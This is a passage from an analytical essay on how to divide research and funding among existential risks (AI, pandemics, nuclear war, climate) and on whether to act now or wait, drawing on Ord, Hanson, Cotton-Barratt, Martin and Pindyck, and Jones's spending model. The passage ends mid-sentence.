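Someone who thinks the AI risk is one in a million would assign one researcher to AI for about every 35,000 working on the other three risks. But only the ratios between the probabilities matter, so a sceptic who thinks all of Ord's figures are ten times too high should still put 739 people on AI. To argue for a smaller share, the sceptic needs a reason to distrust the AI estimate more than the others. One such reason is that there is a historical record for nuclear war and pandemics but not for AI catastrophe.

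### Why a small donor should not copy the ideal portfolio

Ord advises people to use their own resources to move the world's portfolio towards the ideal, and the critique endorses this advice. A donor who can pay for ten researchers would usually be mistaken to copy the first division by putting seven on AI and most of the others on pandemics, because other people have already assigned the rest of the workforce.

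Suppose the world has 500 people working on AI, 100 on pandemics, 250 on nuclear war and 150 on climate change, and the donor accepts Ord's figures. Pandemics then have 41% of their ideal number of people, while AI has 68%. With logarithmic returns, these percentages determine where the next person would do more good, even though AI is short by more people (239, compared with 146 for pandemics). That person would do about 1.7 times as much good on pandemics as on AI, so all ten of the donor's people should work on pandemics. Dividing the ten in the ideal proportions would achieve about 28% less. The donor could add 66 people to pandemics before the next person would do more good on AI.

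*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes Ord's similar advice that individuals and small groups put their efforts "into a single risk". Specialising also saves them from learning several fields. But many small donors may see the same gap and all try to fill it. If ten donors each add 66 people to the pandemics field, it will have 760, far more than its share. Donors who are likely to make the same choice should therefore plan as if they were one large donor.

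### Why catastrophes cannot be ranked one at a time

The proportional rule assumes that the budget is fixed and that work on one risk doesn't change the value of work on another. Both assumptions can fail when measures against the risks are expensive enough to make a whole society poorer. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society may then be right not to avert a catastrophe, even though averting it, considered alone, would be worth more than it costs.

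In their simplest example, two catastrophes will happen later unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. Welfare is −(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later), so losing a given amount of consumption reduces welfare more when people are poorer.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
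|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each prevention project is worth funding on its own, because society would give up to 40% of its consumption for it and the project costs only 35%. But once society has paid for one project, it would give up at most 33% of what it has left to prevent the other catastrophe. The second project still costs 35%, so society should fund only one, even though the two catastrophes are identical.

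Martin and Pindyck's full model has catastrophes that strike at random, at known average rates, and reduce consumption each time. For each type, *w* is the largest share of consumption that society would give up permanently to be rid of it, and *τ* is the share it would actually have to give up. With the same attitude to losses as in the simple example, the benefit of removing a catastrophe is *B* = 1 ÷ (1 − *w*) − 1, and the cost is *K* = 1 ÷ (1 − *τ*) − 1. Benefits add up across catastrophes but costs multiply, so society should choose the set that gives the highest value of

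(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s).

In an example with three catastrophes, society would pay 50% of consumption to avert catastrophe A, and averting it costs 33%. Society would pay 37.5% each to avert B and C, and averting each costs 20%.

| Catastrophes averted | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1.33 |
| B | 1.28 |
| A and B | 1.39 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

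A government that ranks catastrophes A, B and C and works down the list will avert A and B and then stop, because also averting C would make things worse. It would have done better to avert B and C but not A. The only sure way to find the best set to avert is to compare every combination.

Martin and Pindyck illustrate their model with rough figures for seven catastrophes: a severe virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. All seven pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but with the attitude to losses used above, society should avert only five, leaving out climate change and earthquakes. If people are much more averse to large losses, climate change joins the list because a climate catastrophe is improbable but very severe. Bioterrorism and storms drop off, and earthquakes stay off. Martin and Pindyck call the numbers speculative, so the way the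 list changes with aversion to losses is more informative than either list.

Martin and Pindyck's result matters little for research grants. A billion dollars a year is roughly a thousandth of 1% of the world economy, and they accept that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for a limited number of projects that small. Their result would matter if governments considered measures that cost several percent of output, such as giving up most of the economic gains from AI for decades. A government that had already paid for such a measure would have less to spend on preventing pandemics, and spending it would be a greater sacrifice.

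Martin and Pindyck also find that averting one catastrophe is worth more when society also faces others. In the two-catastrophe example, society would pay 40% to prevent one catastrophe when it also faces the other, but only 33% if there were no other, because the other catastrophe would leave people poorer and a further loss would then hurt them more. The opposite is true of extinction risks. If two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. If there were only one danger, removing it would raise the chance by 50 points. The effect is small at the probabilities Ord gives. Eliminating a 10% risk from AI raises the chance of survival by 9.7 points rather than 10 if there is also a 1 in 30 risk from pandemics.

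### Which world gets saved

Preventing one existential catastrophe may be worth more than preventing another, even if both are equally probable. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, argues that the value of the future may depend on which disaster people had to avert to reach it. An asteroid could hit any civilisation, so we learn nothing about a civilisation from its need to deflect one. Nuclear war is more likely in a violent civilisation, so a world that needed saving from it is more likely to be violent, and its future may be worse.

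Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people are peaceful and would have a future worth 100 units, and a 20% chance that they are violent and would have a future worth only 10. An asteroid is equally likely in both cases, so the future it would destroy is worth 82 units on average. Nuclear war has a 1% chance of destroying the peaceful world and a 20% chance of destroying the violent one. If it happens, there is therefore a five in six chance that the world it destroys is the violent one, and the lost future is worth 25 units on average. Preventing an asteroid strike would be worth more than three times as much as preventing an equally probable nuclear war. If the violent world's future were worse than nothing, preventing the war could do harm.

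One reader of the post objected that some nuclear wars would start by accident, which would be weak evidence of how violent people are. Trammell agreed that much of the work against nuclear war also prevents accidents. Another reader argued that people's behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances, so one war that nearly happened is poor evidence of how their descendants will behave. These are good reasons to make the adjustment smaller than in the invented example.

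It's also unclear whether the argument favours work on AI. One reader guessed that a careful analysis would favour it over work on nuclear war. But a world that only just avoids an AI catastrophe may have had reckless developers, and reckless people could waste the future in other ways. Another reader had used Trammell's reasoning in several comparisons and wasn't sure it had ever produced a useful conclusion. The argument makes little difference to a funder who mainly wants to protect people alive today, because those people's deaths would be just as bad in either world.

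### Risks that raise or lower one another

Some measures reduce one risk but increase another. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group led by Seth Baum, calls these "risk-risk tradeoffs" in *Cross-Risk Evaluation & Prioritization*. Nuclear power, for instance, can reduce global warming but increase the risk of nuclear war. Baum has also studied using nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids, which could affect the risk of war too.

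A planner can assess such measures by adding up their effects on all the risks. Suppose a programme of nuclear power would cut the risk from climate change by a tenth and raise the risk from nuclear war by a twentieth. By Ord's figures, the two risks are equally large, so the programme would reduce total existential risk. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, the risk of nuclear war is 5%, so the programme would add a quarter of a percentage point to it. The programme would then be worthwhile only if the risk of a climate catastrophe that kills 5 billion people is above 2.5%.

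Wars between great powers could make several catastrophes more likely at once, since governments at war may take chances with weapons and new technologies that they would otherwise avoid. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes Ord's guess that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. Ord puts the total risk at one in six, so war between them accounts for about 1.7 percentage points, which is about half his figure for engineered pandemics and 17 times his figure for nuclear war alone.

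Adding great power war as a row in the table of 1,000 researchers would count some risk twice, because its 1.7 points include some of the risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, which is already in the table. It makes more sense to compare particular projects by how much they reduce the total risk. A peace project that cut the chance of great power war by 10% would reduce the total by about 0.17 points, as much as an AI project that cut the risk from AI by 1.7%.

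Other measures help after a disaster has begun, whatever caused it. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* sorts disasters by the vital systems they would damage, how they would spread and why prevention or mitigation might fail, partly to find overlaps where one measure could help against several. For example, nuclear war, a supervolcano and a large asteroid could all ruin harvests by blocking sunlight, so plans to grow food without much sun could save lives in all three. *A critique of The Precipice* favours stores of food, medicine and knowledge because they may also help in disasters that nobody has foreseen.

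How these broad measures compare with work on AI depends on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a programme would cut the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change by a tenth each but leave the risk from AI unchanged, because stored food wouldn't protect people from an AI that had taken control. By Ord's figures, the programme would remove 0.35 percentage points of existential risk. If the risk from AI is 10%, an AI project would need to cut it by only 3.5%, to 9.65%, to do as much good. But if the risk from AI is 0.1%, even eliminating it would do less than a third as much good as the programme.

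### What funders spend

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* by 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million, and it plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. Its grants for technical research, only one part of its AI work, rose from $40 million in 2024 to an expected $130 million or more in 2025, according to the notice for *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau*. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the foundation's staff say they also advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions of dollars to give.

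Totals over several years are less certain. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion to AI safety by the middle of 2026. Fortune (2025) reports a tally by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, in which a few donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a map of the funding that comes to nearly $3 billion, but it combines past and projected grants, so the total is neither a sum already spent nor a yearly budget. All these figures leave out most of what AI companies and governments spend on safety.

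Spending has grown more than a hundredfold since 2017. If returns are logarithmic and tractability hasn't changed, someone who has raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 10% over that time would value an additional dollar of spending about as much as they did in 2017, while someone whose estimate has stayed at 10% would value it much less than before.

The proportional rule can be used to judge whether $1 billion a year is too much to spend on AI risk. The table shows how much the other risks would have to receive for the division to follow the rule.

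| Risk | Matching yearly sum, by Ord's figures | Matching yearly sum, by Shulman and Thornley's |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Pandemics | $333 million | $300 million |
| Nuclear war | $10 million | $500 million |
| Climate change | $10 million | – |
| Asteroids | $10,000 | – |

The last row uses Ord's estimate that an asteroid or comet has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. NASA's DART mission, which changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022, cost more than $300 million, enough to spend $10,000 a year for 30,000 years. The proportional rule is a poor guide to spending on asteroids, so this comparison doesn't show that DART wasted money. The rule assumes that all risks are equally tractable, but asteroids are unusually tractable because astronomers can find the large ones and calculate their paths. Ord's version also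 counts only existential catastrophes, so it leaves out smaller asteroids that could destroy a city without threatening humanity.

Climate change also receives vastly more than its matching sum. The world invested about $2 trillion in clean energy in 2024. Counting the whole sum as spending on existential risk would be misleading, because most investors wanted electricity or a profit, and most governments that encouraged them also wanted to prevent ordinary climate damage. But even a tiny fraction of it would be far above $10 million. Someone who cares only about existential risk and accepts Ord's figures would therefore have little reason to give the next dollar to general work on climate change.

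Estimates of current spending on pandemics and nuclear war depend on which work is counted. If preventing pandemics includes all disease surveillance and vaccine research, the world spends far more than $333 million a year on it. But Ord's figure is for engineered pandemics, and much of that work would do little against a pathogen designed to spread unnoticed. A donor who accepts Ord's figures should prefer funding work on engineered pathogens to funding AI safety if the former receives less than a third as much money. Under Shulman and Thornley's figures, a donor should prefer funding work on nuclear war if the relevant work receives less than half as much as AI safety. Spending on nuclear forces is hard to classify because governments pay for them partly to deter attacks, but people disagree about whether they reduce the danger or cause it.

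Money is also a poor measure of effort when people are scarce. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that if it hires one fewer, the money usually sits in an account for another year. If so, an extra person who can judge proposals well may do much more for AI safety at the moment than an extra million dollars. A donor and a job-seeker with the same view of the risks could therefore reasonably choose to focus on different ones.

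The shortage of people may get worse. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that new wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed. The projection covers giving to all causes, but if a twentieth of the money went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year. By Ord's figures, work on engineered pandemics would then need about $1 billion a year to keep its share.

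Much of this money depends on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to the field if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on a draft suggested that the loss might not matter much because funding would be worth less then, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. That may be true for AI safety, but pandemics and nuclear war would be as dangerous as before, and projects to prevent them would also lose funding if they relied on the same donors.

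## Research now, act now or wait

A funder who wants to reduce a catastrophic risk could pay for safety research now, pay for a study of how serious the danger is, or save the money until people understand the danger better. Waiting can be right even for a very serious risk, provided that later work would achieve much more than work today and would still come in time.

### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson argued for waiting in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, where he also proposed dividing effort by probability. He agreed that AI would eventually be a large part of the world and would deserve a fair amount of work. But he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, so most of that work should come later.

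One of Hanson's reasons for waiting was that people will know more about the problem later and will waste less effort on the wrong parts of it. Unspent money can also grow. At a return of 3% a year above inflation, $1 million becomes about $2.4 million in 30 years. Hanson also thinks safety work is rarely useful without a concrete design. Engineers who assess a nuclear plant go through the plans asking what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke, and they change the design to prevent the worst failures. Most of the failures they study never happen, but they couldn't study them with only a vague idea of a power station.

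Hanson asked the interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. It would have been absurd for them to build a field of nuclear safety. The comparison is a good argument for waiting if AI is centuries away, but not if it is ten or twenty years away. Someone who began studying nuclear war in 1935 would have started ten years before Hiroshima, which is hardly too early. Hanson accepted that people should build a field shortly before they need it.

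He always wanted some people working on AI risk, because somebody has to keep asking whether it is time to start, and only people who have thought about the problem can answer. He said that "a dozen could be fine", and that 100 would probably be enough for abstract thinking about what might go wrong. He also suggested a tracking system in which experts would list the obstacles that AI had and hadn't overcome, and would call for more work once AI was close.

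Hanson also worried that early warnings would make people distrust later ones. Enthusiasts have announced for 50 years that the time for space colonisation has come, so people may not listen when it does. He was less concerned about 100 cautious experts than about 100,000 fans, whose message nobody can control. This is a good reason for caution in public predictions, but it hardly applies to technical research done without publicity.

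### How much warning to expect

Anyone who waits needs enough warning to prepare in time. Hanson accepted that waiting would be a mistake if AI appeared suddenly, in one place, and already too powerful to influence. Since nobody would know the date in advance, people would have to prepare immediately. Eliezer Yudkowsky had put this argument to him more than a decade earlier. Hanson thought the scenario was possible but that many people overestimated its probability.

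Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few large jumps. Suppose human-level AI will take 200 years on average. If it depends on a single discovery that is equally likely in any year, the chance of it arriving is 1 in 200 next year and almost 10% within 20 years. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, it might take 200 years, give or take 10%, and the chance within 20 years is practically zero.

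Hanson thought most progress consists of small improvements. In every academic field, the most-cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, was a jump, but thought it no more surprising than other jumps in the previous 70 years of computing.

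Progress in small steps gives people plenty of warning only if they know how far they have to go. Hanson thought experienced AI researchers did know, and that they agreed AI wasn't close. Recent experience makes this doubtful. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He is only one person, but he knew the technology well and still had very little warning. Even if Hanson is right that progress is fairly smooth, he could be wrong that experts will see the important changes coming.

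### Which work to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord separated work that should come early from work that should wait. Like Hanson, he thought people understand distant problems poorly, which he called "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might discover that another risk was larger, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord found it plausible that research on a specific danger was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

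Other work is worth more if people do it early:

- Course setting means finding out whether the whole effort is going in the wrong direction. An early correction saves more wasted work than a late one.
- Self-improvement includes education and better-run organisations. A student who takes a degree at 20 has longer to use it than one who takes it at 50.
- Growth means raising money or recruiting people. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce 100 hours of work later.
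- Some research has to happen in stages, just as builders must finish one storey before starting the next. Hiring more people at the end can't fully make up for a late start.

Ord was least sure how much it matters that work has to be done in stages, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

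Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among those who belonged to a group of 100 leading AI researchers, it was 2050. Because most of the risk seemed to be 25 to 35 years away, he recommended spending the next decade mainly on strategy, training and recruitment, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or persuade mainstream academics to take it seriously.

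People who can't foresee the design of a dangerous technology can still acquire money, skills and political influence, and can use them on a different problem if their first guess is wrong. This only partly answers Hanson's example of the year 1000, because nobody then could have kept such resources together for nine centuries, though doing so for 30 years is much more realistic.

### Preparing for early and late arrival

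Under Ord's schedule, AI could arrive before much of the direct research had begun. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt argued that people might be doing too little to prepare for early arrival, even though it was unlikely. If AI arrived early, few people would have worked on safety, so each one's work would make a bigger difference than if AI arrived late, after many others had had time to contribute.

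Cotton-Barratt compared work that would help if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in the 50 years after that. Assuming logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work on early arrival, relative to late arrival, is the product of three ratios:

- the probability of early arrival, divided by the probability of late arrival;
- the relevance of present work to early arrival, divided by its relevance to late arrival;
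- the total resources that safety work will have received if AI arrives late, divided by the total if it arrives early.

In the last ratio, late arrival comes first because extra work achieves less when more has already been done. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio, and also how much past work had prepared for late rather than early arrival.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
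|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early ÷ late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total resources, late ÷ early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Past work, late ÷ early | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The first three medians multiply to 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. On these figures, an extra unit of work on early arrival would do about three times as much good as one on late arrival, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely. If the medians of 1.5 and 10 are right, the extra unit does more good on early arrival as long as early arrival is at least a fifteenth as likely as late arrival.

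This calculation assumes that present work has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried assuming that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. A 1% increase in the total so far then keeps it 1% higher than it would have been. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whenever AI arrives. The calculation therefore uses the percentage that one unit adds to the work already done, instead of the total resources. The medians now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable.

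Cotton-Barratt thought the truth probably lay between the two versions. The estimates also varied so much that using one researcher's instead of another's could reverse the answer. The version without growth gives 0.12 if every ratio takes its lowest estimate and 153 if every ratio takes its highest. The model is therefore weak evidence that early arrival deserves more work than late arrival, but better evidence that people shouldn't ignore early arrival just because it is improbable.

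Cotton-Barratt also suggested why people might ignore it. If the available evidence implies a 1% chance that AI arrives early, then in most of the other 99% of cases people will look back with better understanding and conclude that the chance was effectively zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste afterwards, even if the work is a good bet.

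### Judging the advice from 2026

The early period in Cotton-Barratt's model runs until 2035, so nobody knows yet whether AI will arrive in it. But early arrival looks much more likely than it did in 2015, even without the November 2026 forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range is from 3 to 100 years away.

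Suppose someone thinks AI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 40% chance of arriving in the following 50 years. The ratio of probabilities is then 1 instead of 0.22. With the other medians from 2015, work on early arrival is 15 times as valuable as work on late arrival without growth effects, and three times as valuable with them. The other medians are also out of date, since far more money now goes to AI safety. But to reverse the 15-fold advantage, safety work would have to receive at least 1.5 times as much in total if AI arrived early as if it arrived late. That is hard to imagine, because most work done before 2035 will still be useful afterwards.

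Ord's older advice also points towards more direct research now. The decade he recommended for strategy and recruitment ended in 2024, and his median date is now 12 years away, compared with the 25 to 35 years he assumed in 2014.

If AI arrives by 2035, that won't prove that Cotton-Barratt gave good advice and Hanson gave bad advice, and late arrival wouldn't show that preparing for early arrival had been a mistake. Someone who bets their savings on rolling a six has made a foolish decision even if they win. The median ratio of 0.22 implies an 18% chance that AI would arrive in the first 20 years, if it was going to arrive within 70. Events with an 18% chance happen more than one time in six, so early arrival wouldn't show that the estimate was too low.

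It is fairer to judge the advice by what people knew when they gave it. Hanson was right that if AI was at least a century away, most direct safety research in 2019 would be premature. His confidence that it was so far away is harder to defend. He acknowledged in the interview with AI Impacts that researchers typically said 40 or 50 years, but he discounted their answers, partly because they gave much later dates for when most people would lose their jobs. Inconsistent answers should make us less sure of any date, but they don't justify relying on the later one. Someone who was unsure whether AI was 30 or 200 years away should have wanted more than a dozen people preparing for it.

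In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), Schubert allows that caution may have favoured distant dates for transformative AI five or ten years ago, but isn't sure that it still does. Hanson argues for waiting again in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), but accepts that he may be missing something that others understand.

His view that useful safety work needs concrete systems has held up better than his forecast. It is now a reason to do more safety work, because researchers can run AI agents and study how they fail. Building a field early also seems to have been useful in at least one case. Ord recalls that ten years ago, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", he didn't know what Dafoe meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. This is one success that Ord remembers, and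 other early fields may have failed, but people who started in 2026 would not have ten years' experience.

People who expect AI very soon could make the opposite mistake and give up everything that takes more than a year or two. Ord considers a book that needs five years to have much effect. He estimates a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it will remain their best option about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first. Someone who sees an 80% chance of arrival within five years should be much more reluctant to write the book, because it would keep only 20% of its expected value and would have to be at least five times as good as a project that has its effect immediately.

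A large organisation can avoid relying on a single arrival date for transformative AI by funding some projects that will produce results next year and others that will take ten years. Ord thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already specialise in AI risk may do too little to prepare for late arrival. In August, according to Wiblin, he kept his median estimate at 2038 but couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

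### Paying to find out

One reason to wait is to learn something that would improve the decision. The expected improvement is called the value of information. It is easiest to calculate for perfect information, which removes all uncertainty about a question, and the result is an upper limit on the value of any real study of that question.

Suppose a programme costs 10 and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that causes a loss of 1,000. A funder thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.2% and a 10% chance that it is 6%.

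| | If the risk is 0.2% | If the risk is 6% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss averted by the programme | 1 | 30 | 3.9 |
| Net gain from funding it at once | −9 | 20 | −6.1 |
| Net gain from deciding with perfect information | 0 | 20 | 2 |

The programme averts 3.9 on average and costs 10, so the funder shouldn't start it now. But if the funder could first learn the true risk, there is a 10% chance that the answer would lead to a gain of 20, so perfect information is worth 2. A funder can therefore be right to reject an expensive safety programme and still have good reason to pay for research into the risk.

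A real study would be worth less. Suppose it detected the higher risk 80% of the time but raised a false alarm 10% of the time when the risk was low. The funder should start the programme only after an alarm. On average, this policy averts a loss of 2.5 and costs 1.7, so the study is worth about 0.8. A study that couldn't change the funder's decision would be worth nothing for this purpose.

Information is most valuable when the decision is close. In this example, the programme is worth funding immediately if the funder's credence in the higher risk is above 31%. At 31%, perfect information is worth about 6. At 90%, it is worth only 0.9, because the funder is already fairly sure the programme is a good idea.

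The expected loss from delay also grows as the danger looks more likely. If the funder's credence in the higher risk is 50%, funding the programme now gives an expected net gain of 5.5. Waiting for a perfect answer would give 10 if the answer were certain to come in time. But if there is more than a 45% chance that it comes too late for the programme to help, the funder should start now. At the original credence of 10%, the programme isn't worth starting without more information, so the funder loses nothing by waiting for the study.

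Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applies the idea to asteroids, comets and nuclear war. Because published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, Barrett measures how much each option reduces the probability of catastrophe per dollar rather than putting a price on prevention. The paper then calculates how much research could cost before doing it would reduce that probability no more per dollar than choosing an option without research.

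The options were tracking and deflecting asteroids, at $7.5 billion over 30 years, and storing a year's food for everyone on Earth, at $1.8 trillion. Barrett assumed that tracking would reduce only the risk from easily visible asteroids and comets, while stored food would also help after a nuclear war or an impact by a comet too dark to see in time. Nobody knows how well either would work, so Barrett ran the model with 10,000 random combinations of values, in which each measure cut the relevant risks by between 10% and 90%.

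| Risks considered | Better option on average | Chance that it really is the better option | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Tracking and deflection | 99.9% | $400 million |
| Asteroids, comets and nuclear war | Stored food | 80% | $2 billion |

Adding nuclear war to the analysis reversed the choice and made perfect information five times as valuable. Even an accurate study of asteroids alone could therefore lead a planner to choose the wrong programme. Barrett used simple inputs to illustrate the method, so the dollar figures aren't a guide to a real research budget, but the reversal supports research that compares several risks at once.

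Useful information about AI is harder to get than information about asteroids. Argument changed few minds in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but measurement may change more. METR's examination of Anthropic contributed to a large change in the AI Futures Project's forecasts within a week. However, that examination was mainly about how fast AI research is going, and a funder also needs to know how likely a disaster is and whether a safety programme would prevent it.

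Ord doubts that the uncertainty about dates will go away before transformative AI arrives. If he is right, a government that waits for certainty will be left with only the crudest responses. He also warns officials against choosing whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't.

### Preparations that cannot wait

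Some people who expect superintelligent AI think it will solve most other problems, so the only urgent task is to make sure that it does what people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, such as searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon find them far faster. But they argue that other preparations will be impossible or much less useful by the time superintelligent AI can help.

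Some problems will arise before superintelligent AI does. For example, a group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. Superintelligent AI would then not help restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.

Institutions also need time. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, officials have to learn about a subject before they can make good decisions, and elected leaders usually serve for years. AI might speed up technology without speeding up any of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum.

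Early rules may be hard to change. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space treaty stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligent AI. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, so they could agree in advance to share the benefits. But once one country had superintelligent AI, it would no longer have a reason to share and could break the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible would be very hard, which is a reason to work on enforcement now as well as on the agreement itself.

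Work done now can also affect who gets help from advanced AI, and when. In March 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Governments could change their purchasing rules and train their staff before they urgently need AI's advice. AI researchers can influence companies by refusing to work for the least responsible ones, but they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

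Hanson doubted that people had to solve many big problems together in advance, though he accepted that a treaty against building a weapon could be one. The examples from MacAskill and Moorhouse are a strong reply where people and institutions cause the delay, because it is clear that treaties and training take years even without knowing how future AI will work. The examples are less convincing where the work depends on a detailed picture of the future. Rules for settling other star systems, for instance, could turn out to be as misguided as nuclear policy written in the year 1000. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary ban on sending probes beyond the Solar System, which avoids some of this difficulty by leaving the decision to people who will know more.

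Whether to act now also depends on what the action costs. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to trying to buy home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. Insuring against an unlikely fire makes sense because insurance is cheap, and they think many preparations for an intelligence explosion are cheap as well. Training some officials could easily be worth the cost even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, but halting a whole industry would be worthwhile only if one were much more likely.

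Governments and companies can reduce the downsides further by agreeing now on what they will do if a particular warning sign appears. A company might promise to add safeguards once tests show that its AI has a dangerous ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance to treat an intelligence explosion as having begun once AI has automated, for example, half the work of machine-learning researchers. This resembles Hanson's tracking system, and people who disagree about dates could still accept it. But somebody outside the companies has to be able to tell when AI has passed the threshold, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest this could be difficult.

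## How much a society should pay to lower the risk

Governments have a standard method for deciding how much to spend on saving lives. Economists who apply it to AI have reached answers ranging from nothing to most of what a society consumes. The economists differ mainly over how much spending can reduce the risk and whose lives count.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected life saved. It is not the amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

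Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can infer it from behavior, such as spending on smoke alarms and bike helmets or the extra pay employers offer workers who service nuclear reactors. The U.S. Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, in a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

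These figures come from small risks, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Scaling them up in proportion implies that an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Few people could pay that much at once, and each further dollar would be a greater sacrifice than the last. For large risks, economists therefore need a model of what people give up by paying.

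### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts by comparing the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting economic activity, to contain a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones acknowledges that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount for Covid, so he uses the comparison only as a rough benchmark.

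In his model, a society divides its income between consumption and work to prevent extinction. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending more makes people poorer during the period but more likely to survive the end of it. At the best division,

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *δ* is the remaining risk, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries values he considers low, with an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption. The product of these values is 1.8%, so the society should spend nearly 1.8% of GDP.

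Effectiveness and the remaining risk both change as spending rises, so Jones also solves the model in full. He uses these inputs:

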